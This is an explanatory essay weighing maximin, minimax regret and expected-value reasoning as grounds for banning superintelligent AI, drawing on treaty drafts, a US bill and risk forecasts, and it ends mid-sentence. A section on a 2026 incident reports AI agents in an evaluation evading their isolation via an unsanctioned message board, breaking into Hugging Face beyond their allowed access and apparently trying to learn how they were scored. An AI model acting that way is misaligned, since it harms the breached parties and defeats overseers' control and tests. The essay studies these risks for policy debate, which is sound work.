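# Maximin and minimax regret as justifications for banning AI capabilities under deep uncertainty

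## Capability bans and the rules for choosing without probabilities

A capability ban is a rule that forbids building or deploying AI with a specified ability, regardless of the benefit expected in a particular case. Lawmakers, campaigners and researchers have proposed several, most aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Some of them think catastrophe is likely. Others argue that because nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, nobody should run the risk. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, includes rules for people who lack probabilities. The two best known are maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Whether either rule supports a ban depends on the alternatives and on how well each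 option would turn out.

The main alternatives to a ban are a licence, which permits building or deploying a system under conditions such as passing a safety test or admitting inspectors, and free permission, which has no conditions. A very strict licence can look like a ban, since a regulator may refuse every applicant, but the regulator still has to consider each case. A ban applies to everyone without case-by-case review, so a hospital that wants a forbidden system for drug design is refused just as a weapons laboratory is.

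### The proposals in late 2026

The most sweeping text is a draft treaty by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. It accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by any means". It also requires parties to stop activities that materially advance toward ASI, because of "the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". In the preamble to the annotated version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the parties still undertake to preserve access to the benefits of AI.

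Other MIRI researchers have turned the idea into limits that inspectors could check. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the upper limit. The agreement would also keep anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored buildings, and it would restrict research into better training algorithms. Scher and colleagues use the cap on computing as a stand-in for a capability ban, since nobody knows what scale of training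 produces dangerous abilities.

They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. As a fallback, MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research, which describes the situation in April 2026, proposes building an "off switch" first and deciding later whether to use it. The off switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is a nonbinding call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done ..." and strong public support. It does not specify who would judge whether these conditions are met. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed it in late 2025.

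Capability bans have reached draft legislation in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines the banned AI by its capabilities, as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban certain "precursor" abilities, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and deceiving humans. It would pause other advanced AI until a new federal department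 has written safety rules, and then require a licence, with firms submitting plans before development and getting final approval before public deployment.

The bill defines the banned AI as matching humans across a broad range of tasks. This is a far lower bar than the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement, which describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Read literally, the bill's definition could cover systems that companies already sell. The wider the definition, the more benefit the ban gives up, and no decision rule can produce a sensible answer until the ban's scope is settled.

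The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. That day's Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027.

At the United Nations the usual phrase is "red lines", meaning limits that states would agree no AI developer or user may cross. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for them before the Human Rights Council in September 2026. He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). A red line could ban a capability, or it could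 forbid only a use, such as a kind of surveillance, and leave the underlying capability alone.

Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for less than a ban. At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no prohibition among his requests, and the summit's closing document dealt with investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Even this meets resistance, as President Trump used a speech to the General Assembly in September to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the end of 2026, the proposed bans on superintelligence are a draft treaty,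 a model agreement, a petition and a bill, and none is in force.

### Two arguments for a ban

Two employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in similar-sounding statements, but one appealed to the likelihood of catastrophe and the other to how extreme the possible outcomes are. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out "extremely right or extremely wrong" and objected to "playing such games".

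Scholz claims that a catastrophe is probable. If so, the case for a ban needs no special rule, because anyone who weighs outcomes by their likelihood will want to avoid a probable catastrophe. Cerón Uribe's statement puts no probability on either outcome, so it supports a ban only when combined with a rule for choosing without probabilities. Maximin and minimax regret are two possible rules.

The argument from likelihood does not require that catastrophe be more likely than not. Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", and they point to the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. Their reasoning multiplies a probability by a loss, so it belongs with Scholz's argument, even though the probability is fairly low.

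MIRI's case rests mainly on how likely catastrophe is. Its summary calls catastrophe and human extinction the likely "default outcome", and Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The MIRI texts also appeal to uncertainty, but about timing. The draft treaty cites uncertainty about when further progress would produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set their computing threshold low and want conservative limits now because the field cannot predict when dangerous abilities will appear. This uncertainty is compatible with confidence about the outcome, since someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone can still have no idea whether the next training run will produce it.

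Whether superintelligence would be catastrophic once built is a separate question from whether a given step leads to it. Ignorance about the second question can justify adding a safety margin to a ban already defended on other grounds, but it cannot justify the ban itself. Critics should watch for arguments that treat uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive as uncertainty about whether it would be catastrophic.

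Scher and colleagues mix the two approaches again when they discuss how long a halt should last. They want preparations for a long pause because nobody knows how hard it is to align advanced AI with human aims. In the same passage, they say leaders should weigh the likelihood and consequences of different risks and benefits for pauses of different lengths, which is ordinary probabilistic reasoning.

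The Future of Life Institute's statement leans toward treating the probability of catastrophe as unknown. It gives no probability and lists extinction as a "potential" harm at the end of a range that begins with economic obsolescence. The institute's press release similarly refers to "even the possibility" of extinction. A ban that stands until scientists agree on safety puts the burden of proof on developers, which makes most sense if the danger is uncertain. Individual signatories may still believe that catastrophe is likely.

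Sanders and Casar also argue mostly from ignorance, though they cite some evidence of danger. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office, Sanders complains that company leaders admit they "do not fully understand the technology" and that it is escaping their control. Casar says superintelligence "could risk" American lives. The announcement also describes incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. These incidents are evidence about the probability of harm, so the more weight the sponsors give them, the less they need a rule for choosing without probabilities. Türk also objected in his speech that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, a complaint about accountability that would stand whatever the odds of catastrophe.

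*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for documenting whether decision makers understand enough to decide, and uses the Yudkowsky–Soares treaty as a stress test. It puts the treaty in the most uncertain of its four classes, which covers systems with no predecessors and no mature theory, where experience can check neither the answer nor the argument for it. It also describes the consequences of a mistake on each side. If nations refuse the treaty and the book is right, humanity dies out. If a nation halts needlessly, it gives up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that carry on. Whatever argument Yudkowsky and Soares intended to make, a legislator who finds the book neither convincing nor dismissible faces a decision under ignorance, because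 there is no agreed probability for either mistake.

### States, payoffs and three rules

A standard decision problem has a list of options and a list of states. A state is one way the world might be that affects how well each option turns out. A payoff, written w(c, s), is the value of option c if the true state is s, and a payoff table lists these values for every option and state. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that the decision maker has to list the states beforehand. The theory deals with "known unknowns", so a danger nobody has thought of is not in the table.

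One option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Decision theorists nearly all agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. Ruling these out usually leaves several options, each best in some states and worse in others, and theorists disagree about how to choose among them.

With probabilities in hand, the usual method is the expected-value rule: choose the option with the highest average value, each outcome weighted by its probability. If p(s) is the probability of state s, the rule says to choose the c that maximises

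Σ p(s) × w(c, s), added up over all states s.

This sum has no definite value under deep uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give each one a reliable single probability. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, notes that much the same idea is called "ambiguity" in decision theory, "Knightian uncertainty" in macroeconomics and "deep uncertainty" in climate science.

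The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book. For each option, find the lowest payoff in its row, then choose the option for which that lowest payoff is highest:

choose c to maximise [ the minimum over s of w(c, s) ].

Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, objected that the rule is too pessimistic, because it considers only the worst state for each option and ignores what the options would yield in all the others. He proposed minimax regret instead. Regret here is an arithmetical quantity and has nothing to do with feelings. It is the gap, in a given state, between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded:

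regret of c in s = [ the maximum over d of w(d, s) ] − w(c, s),

where d runs through all the options. The rule is then to

choose c to minimise [ the maximum over s of the regret of c in s ].

Manski describes minimax regret as minimising the greatest distance from optimality. A missed benefit counts as regret just as a loss does, so a needless ban can incur regret. Under maximin, a missed benefit matters only if it is an option's worst outcome.

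Neither formula contains a probability, which makes both attractive under deep uncertainty. But decision theory doesn't establish that either one is correct. Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no single best way to choose among undominated options, only "reasonable" ways. John Rawls, maximin's most famous defender in philosophy, recommended it only under special conditions. Under minimax regret, adding an option can change how the others rank.

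### A payoff table for bans

The table below has three options and two states. In the harmless state, the capability would do no great damage even if anyone could build it. In the catastrophic state, letting anyone build it would lead to disaster.

| Option | Harmless state | Catastrophic state |
|---|---|---|
| Allow (free permission) | 100 | −1000 |
| Licence | 60 | −400 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

The units are invented for illustration, but they reflect some assumptions. The ban scores 0 in both states because the baseline is a world without the capability, and the ban is assumed to work perfectly and have no drawback beyond the missed benefit, which is generous to the ban. The licence keeps 60% of the benefit, since tests and delays use up some of it, and lets through 40% of the harm, since inspectors miss things. No option dominates another. Allow is best in the harmless state and Ban is best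 in the catastrophic one, while Licence beats Ban in the first and Allow in the second.

Suppose for a moment that the probability of the catastrophic state is known, and call it p. The harmless state then has probability 1 − p, and the expected values are

Allow: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p

Licence: 60(1 − p) − 400p = 60 − 460p

Ban: 0.

A break-even probability is the value of p at which two options have the same expected value. Allow and Licence tie when 100 − 1100p = 60 − 460p, which gives 640p = 40 and p = 6.25%. Licence and Ban tie when 60 − 460p = 0, or p is about 13%. So Allow is best below 6.25%, Licence from there to about 13%, and Ban above that. Without the licence option, Allow and Ban tie when 100 − 1100p = 0, or p is about 9.1%.

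| Probability of the catastrophic state | Allow | Licence | Ban | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 55.4 | 0 | Allow |
| 5% | 45 | 37 | 0 | Allow |
| 10% | −10 | 14 | 0 | Licence |
| 20% | −120 | −32 | 0 | Ban |

The 10% row supports the argument from likelihood only against free permission, which has an expected value below zero with these payoffs. It does not support a ban, because the licence does better. Scher and colleagues would reject the licence's catastrophic payoff of −400, which assumes that it lets through 40% of the harm. They reject licensing on the ground that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, and if that is right, a licence removes little of the danger. At p = 10%, the licence is worth 54 plus a tenth of its catastrophic payoff, so it is worse than a ban once that payoff is below −540, meaning that it lets through more than 54% of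 the harm. If it lets through all of the harm, Allow dominates it, and the choice is between Allow and Ban, which break even at a 9.1% chance of catastrophe. For someone who accepts the 10% figure, the choice between a ban and a licence therefore depends on how much harm inspectors would catch.

The break-even probabilities also depend on the size of the catastrophe. A loss only ten times as large as the benefit is modest if the catastrophe is human extinction. If both catastrophic payoffs were ten times worse, at −10,000 for Allow and −4,000 for Licence, the break-even probabilities would fall to about 0.7% and 1.5%. Someone who thinks the stakes are that high can therefore support a ban at quite a low probability under the expected-value rule, without relying on maximin. But the rule still needs a probability, or at least enough knowledge to place p in one of the three bands. On the original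 payoffs, someone who can say only that p is between 1% and 20% has a reason for each of the three options.

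## Checking whether the probabilities are really missing

A legislator who cannot place p in one of the three bands may have no idea what p is, or may know a range that straddles a break-even point. Maximin and minimax regret are meant for the first case. In the second, the range sometimes settles the choice without them, so anyone judging an argument from ignorance should first find out how much is known about p.

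### From risk to pure uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction. He did not consider roulette uncertain, and considered the weather only moderately so, but he thought nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

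Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, turns the distinction between risk and uncertainty into a scale. A probability known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is a risk for all practical purposes. One known only to lie between 1% and 99% is close to pure uncertainty, in which nobody can give even a range. Bounded uncertainty falls in between, as when an analyst knows only that the probability is above 10% and below 20%. Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and that most problems have manageable bounds. He is less sure about AI, and doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the position is worse than the one Knight described, because nobody can even list all the harms that AI might cause.

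One old way to fill the gap is the principle of insufficient reason, under which people without information treat every possibility as equally likely. In the payoff table, this makes p 50% and gives expected values of −450 for Allow, −170 for Licence and 0 for Ban. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary. Its probabilities depend on how many states are listed, and nothing fixes that number. Someone who splits the harmless state into seven equally harmless variants, according to which industry gains most, has eight states and a p of 12.5%. Licence then has the highest expected value, at 2.5 against 0 for Ban.

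### Whether a vote reveals a probability

Savage proposed minimax regret, but he also championed a view of probability that leaves little room for it. On this view, a probability is a personal degree of belief that people's choices reveal. Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction, writing that we may treat people as if they assigned numbers to every conceivable event. A legislator who prefers the ban to the licence in the payoff table is then acting as if p were above about 13%, and one who prefers free permission is acting as if p were below 6.25%. If Friedman is right, everyone who votes has a probability, and any argument that starts from missing probabilities has a false premise.

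Sunstein answers with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be persuaded to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would consider acting on it. Sunstein adds that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. An observer can infer a probability from behaviour even when no good evidence supports that probability.

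Even extracting a probability from a vote on a ban is doubtful, because a legislator who follows maximin may vote the same way as one who puts p at 20%. Telling an undecided legislator that their vote will reveal the right probability doesn't help them decide, either. Friedman's view is still useful as a check. Supporters of a ban who say they are weighing costs and benefits can ask themselves whether they would defend a figure of 13% in public.

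### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Many people do offer probabilities. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports some of the most recent, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert's figures for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%. The second set matters more for a ban on superintelligence, since in the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers.

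Medians don't show how far apart the individual answers are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of the 2,778 AI researchers in a 2023 survey answered a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Well-known individuals are even further apart. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10–20% and says that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

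Some of the spread comes from different definitions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. The estimates of 0.08% and 1% by the same year are far lower, but they refer to the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. The study's figures don't support a claim about extinction, because its threshold for catastrophe is so much lower.

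Nearly all of these figures also differ from p in the payoff table, which is the probability that letting anyone build the capability would lead to disaster. Forecasters usually estimate the probability of disaster given whatever they expect governments to do. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to bring in protective laws before deaths reached a tenth of humanity, and the median expert put a 50% chance on the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricting the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecast that factors in such restrictions will understate the danger of having none. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That estimate avoids the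 problem, but it is one person's figure and unusually high.

Opinions about policy cannot supply the missing probabilities either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Each answer depends on the researcher's belief about the odds, view of the stakes and attitude to risk, so nobody can infer p from the answers alone.

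### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider what could justify such a forecast to a sceptic. Insurers use past frequencies, but human extinction through AI has no comparable past events. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids using a physical model that links the size of an impact to its frequency, but nobody has such a model for AI. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that these judgements differed widely in a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a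 median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't tell us whose forecasts of remote catastrophes to trust. They imagine two forecasters. The first always gives the true probability of an event. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. To tell them apart by their scores with 95% confidence, an observer would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and roughly a trillion under another. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars while exaggerating the probability of remote catastrophes by a factor of ten thousand.

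They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The results certainly depend on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The two surveys were worded slightly differently and took place more than two years apart, but the audience's self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

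Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is persuasive against anyone who presents 10% as a measurement. It gives less support to their further conclusion that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. If no track record can distinguish 1% from one in a million, forecasts cannot show that the danger is negligible either. They reply that the burden of proof lies with those who would limit people's freedom, and for that reason they set aside the ways forecasts might be too low. This is a principle about legitimate government, not evidence about the size of p. A defender of maximin could accept everything they say about forecasting and cite it as evidence that the probabilities are missing.

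### No probability, or a wide range?

A probability can exist even when people disagree widely about it. Two doctors may disagree about a patient's chances because one has misread the scan. The test is whether the evidence rules out any of the answers. If it rules out the extremes but leaves several figures that a careful person could defend, the uncertainty is bounded. If it rules out nothing, the uncertainty is pure, and the figures people give reflect only their temperaments.

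The 2022 tournament gives some support to the second reading. Participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, yet few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. People who keep their estimates under those conditions may share little evidence that could change their minds. They may also be stubborn, in which case we would learn nothing about p from their disagreement.

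Agreement among estimates is no better a guide to whether the probabilities are missing. In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 large language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers were much closer together than the researchers' had been. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have already written. A legislator should therefore not treat them as 241 independent estimates.

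### When the bounds are enough

Even a wide range of estimates can settle a decision if the whole range is on one side of the break-even point. Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Analysts cannot say how likely any value in that range is, but they don't need to, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In his opposite example, a technology has costs of $500 million and benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, so a ban would be a mistake.

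The method fails when the range crosses the break-even point. Sunstein describes a technology with $900 million in benefits and a wide spectrum of exceptionally serious harms whose probabilities nobody can state. In another of his examples, the costs and benefits both run from zero to $900 billion or far more, and the possible costs include extinction. An advocate of banning superintelligence would say that AI belongs in this category.

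The same test works with ranges of probability. The table below applies it to four sets of estimates, first with the original payoffs (break-even points 6.25% and about 13%) and then with the catastrophic payoffs ten times worse (about 0.7% and 1.5%).

| Estimates, treated as a range for p | Best option, original payoffs | Best option, catastrophe ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, middle half: about 0–1% | Allow | Allow or Licence |
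| AI experts in 2022, middle half: 0.25–12% | Allow or Licence | Any of the three |
| Expert medians for 2100 in 2026, slow to rapid progress: 2–10% | Allow or Licence | Ban |
| AI researchers in 2023, middle 90%: 0–70% | Any of the three | Any of the three |

These ranges are only stand-ins for real bounds. A quarter of the AI experts in 2022 gave answers above 12%, and the forecasts are mismatched with p in the way described above. Still, with the original payoffs, three of the four ranges exclude a ban, and with the worse payoffs, one requires a ban. In the cells where all three options remain, the legislator needs narrower bounds, better knowledge of the payoffs, or one of the rules for choosing with a range of probabilities.

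### Belief and plausibility

A single percentage can also hide how much of it is evidence and how much is guesswork. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for the two separately. In its example, a player has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, the player might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the degree to which the evidence supports rolling one, which Lohn calls belief, is 1/6. As many as four sides could have a star, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides.

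For AI, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into three parts that add up to one: C is certainty that catastrophe will occur, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N).

Lohn applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and a "sceptical" group put it at 0.1%. The organisers had picked 11 people for each side because they disagreed, so the gap exaggerates the spread among experts generally. The sceptics might hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, while the concerned hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. These values produce the two probabilities exactly. On this reading, both groups see equally little evidence for catastrophe but differ over how much evidence there is against it. Nobody asked the participants whether they reasoned this way, so other readings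 are possible, but a legislator would want to know whether this one is right.

Combining experts' beliefs is harder, because the result depends on what their remaining doubt means and which rule is used. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and its plausibility is 100%. If both count the rest as evidence of safety, they agree on catastrophe to the degree 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety to the degree 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 of conflict. One standard method, Yager's rule, treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Another, Dempster's rule, removes the conflict and rescales what remains, which makes belief and plausibility both 4.2%.

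Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming and that the method still tries to quantify the unknowable. Its practical value lies in two questions that he wants policymakers to add to the usual one: how strong is the evidence that an outcome will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not? A plausibility of 99% means only that there is hardly any evidence against the outcome, so a newly invented catastrophe that nobody has investigated has a plausibility of 100%.

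### Which catastrophes may enter the table

Some test must therefore exclude invented catastrophes. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used maximin to build a precautionary principle, a rule that a serious enough threat justifies protective action before science has fully established it. He requires the outcomes considered to be in some appropriate sense "realistic", so that only credible threats count.

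Without such a test, precautionary reasoning can also be used against the precaution, as Neil Manson had shown in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). If a bare possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, an opponent can invoke an equally remote catastrophe that the precaution itself might cause. The payoff table has the same weakness. We could add a third state in which an asteroid is on its way and only the forbidden AI could have deflected it. Ban would get −1000 in that state, while Allow and Licence would do well. The worst payoff would then be −1000 for Allow, −400 for Licence and −1000 for Ban, so maximin would choose the licence instead of the ban, however improbable the asteroid is.

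It is hard to say how much evidence makes a threat realistic. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, start from the common view that regulators should ignore sufficiently improbable risks, and point out that regulators may also be unsure of the estimate. Suppose scientists put the chance of a chemical causing cancer at one in a billion, but their estimate has only a 1% chance of being right. Multiplying the two gives one in a hundred billion, so a less reliable estimate makes the chemical look safer, which is absurd. Setting a separate threshold for each number creates a different problem, since a tiny drop in confidence can then require regulators to act on a risk they would otherwise have ignored, even if the estimated risk is also far lower.

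In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) defends multiplication, provided the outcome is fixed in advance as the worst realistic case. Weak evidence for that outcome is then a reason to take it less seriously. Hopster thinks Carter and Peterson's contrary intuition depends on imagining that something even worse might happen.

Both sides are right about different cases. Shaky evidence that AI could cause extinction weakens the case for including extinction in the table, but doubt about a reassuring estimate, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, is not reassuring. In the chemical example, ordinary probability theory accounts for such doubt by adding a term that the multiplication leaves out, which is the 99% chance that the estimate is wrong times the chance of cancer if it is wrong. If that second chance were 1 in 1,000, the total would be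 almost 1 in 1,000, and the original one in a billion would hardly matter. This calculation is harder for AI because nobody knows the corresponding figure.

Hopster also finds a tension between two of Gardiner's requirements, that decision makers lack reliable probabilities and that they consider only realistic threats. Calling a threat realistic requires evidence, and that evidence supports at least a rough probability. Hopster concludes that the probabilities must be unclear but cannot be wholly absent. Similarly, an advocate cannot consistently claim that superintelligence is a credible threat and that nobody can say anything about its likelihood. The defensible position is bounded uncertainty with very wide bounds.

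For climate change, Hopster lists several kinds of evidence that help to show that an outcome is a real possibility:

- a solid understanding of the mechanism
- independent lines of evidence
- the level and quality of expert agreement
- whether the system is likely to produce surprises
- historical precedents.

Superintelligence meets some of the criteria on this list better than others. Surprises are likely, and researchers can describe mechanisms by which an AI with the wrong goals might escape control, though no one has seen the whole sequence happen. Experts disagree about the size of the danger but agree more on whether it deserves attention, since half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it a probability of 5% or more. That is probably enough to include the catastrophic state in the table. It doesn't justify including every scenario about AI, so an advocate of banning a narrower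 capability has to make the case for that capability separately.

### What the Hugging Face break-in adds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. The report found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

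The break-in is a precedent for part of the feared mechanism. Scribner lists abilities that AI would need to improve greatly before it could cause doomsday, including evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents showed some ability in the first two. Nothing in METR's main findings points to a plan to disempower anyone, and the damage was far below even the 2026 panel's lower threshold for a major harm event, 50 deaths or $100 billion. The incident shows that loss of control over AI agents is a realistic outcome, since it happened on a small scale, but not whether a larger loss of control would be catastrophic or merely expensive.

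How far the break-in should move p depends on how much more likely such an event is in the catastrophic state than in the harmless one. If it were three times as likely, to pick a number for illustration, the odds of catastrophe would triple. On the original payoffs, someone who began at 1% would move to about 3% and still prefer free permission, but someone who began at 5% would move to nearly 14%, past both break-even points, and now prefer a ban. The true ratio could be close to one, though, because clumsy and overeager agents might break into computers even in a world where people always manage to contain them. The 2026 panel's forecasts can't help settle this, because its survey closed a month before the attack.

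The licence's payoff of −400 in the catastrophic state assumes that testing and inspection stop 60% of the harm, but in this incident the agents escaped during a test. If a regulator's own evaluations could fail in the same way, the licence is worth less than the table shows, whatever the value of p.

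## Applying maximin: when the worst case supports a ban

Maximin needs no value for p. The lowest payoff in the table is −1000 for Allow, −400 for Licence and 0 for Ban, so maximin picks Ban.

The size of the capability's benefit does not affect this result. If Allow were worth 100,000 in the harmless state instead of 100, its worst outcome would still be −1000 and Ban would still be the maximin choice. The size of the catastrophe hardly matters either, because even a loss of 1 would put Allow below 0. A licence could match the ban only by preventing all of the harm. The result does depend on Ban's payoff of 0 in both states, which assumes that a ban cannot cause a catastrophe of its own.

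If a ban is unavailable, maximin picks Licence over Allow, since −400 is better than −1000. That ranking makes sense for a disaster that inspectors can make smaller, such as a cyberattack that reaches fewer hospitals. But inspectors either prevent extinction or they don't. If they would prevent it 60% of the time, the −400 is an average of 0 and −1000, weighted by that probability. Without probabilities, we must split the catastrophic state in two, according to whether the inspectors catch the dangerous system. Licence yields −1000 when they miss it, so its worst outcome is as bad as Allow's, and maximin ranks the two equally. Phillips-Robins (2022) makes a similar complaint about pandemics in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*. Every available policy leaves some chance of the worst case, so a policymaker who looks only at worst cases cannot tell which precautions to take.

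### Rawls's conditions

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He argues that they would follow something like maximin, choosing as cautiously as someone whose enemy would assign the places. But he also writes that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". In his example, one decision yields −7, 8 or 12 (in hundreds of dollars) depending on the circumstances, a second yields −8, 7 or 14, and a third yields −5, 6 or 8. Maximin selects the third, although it yields less than both others unless the worst circumstance occurs.

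Rawls borrowed from the economist William Fellner three features that make the rule plausible:

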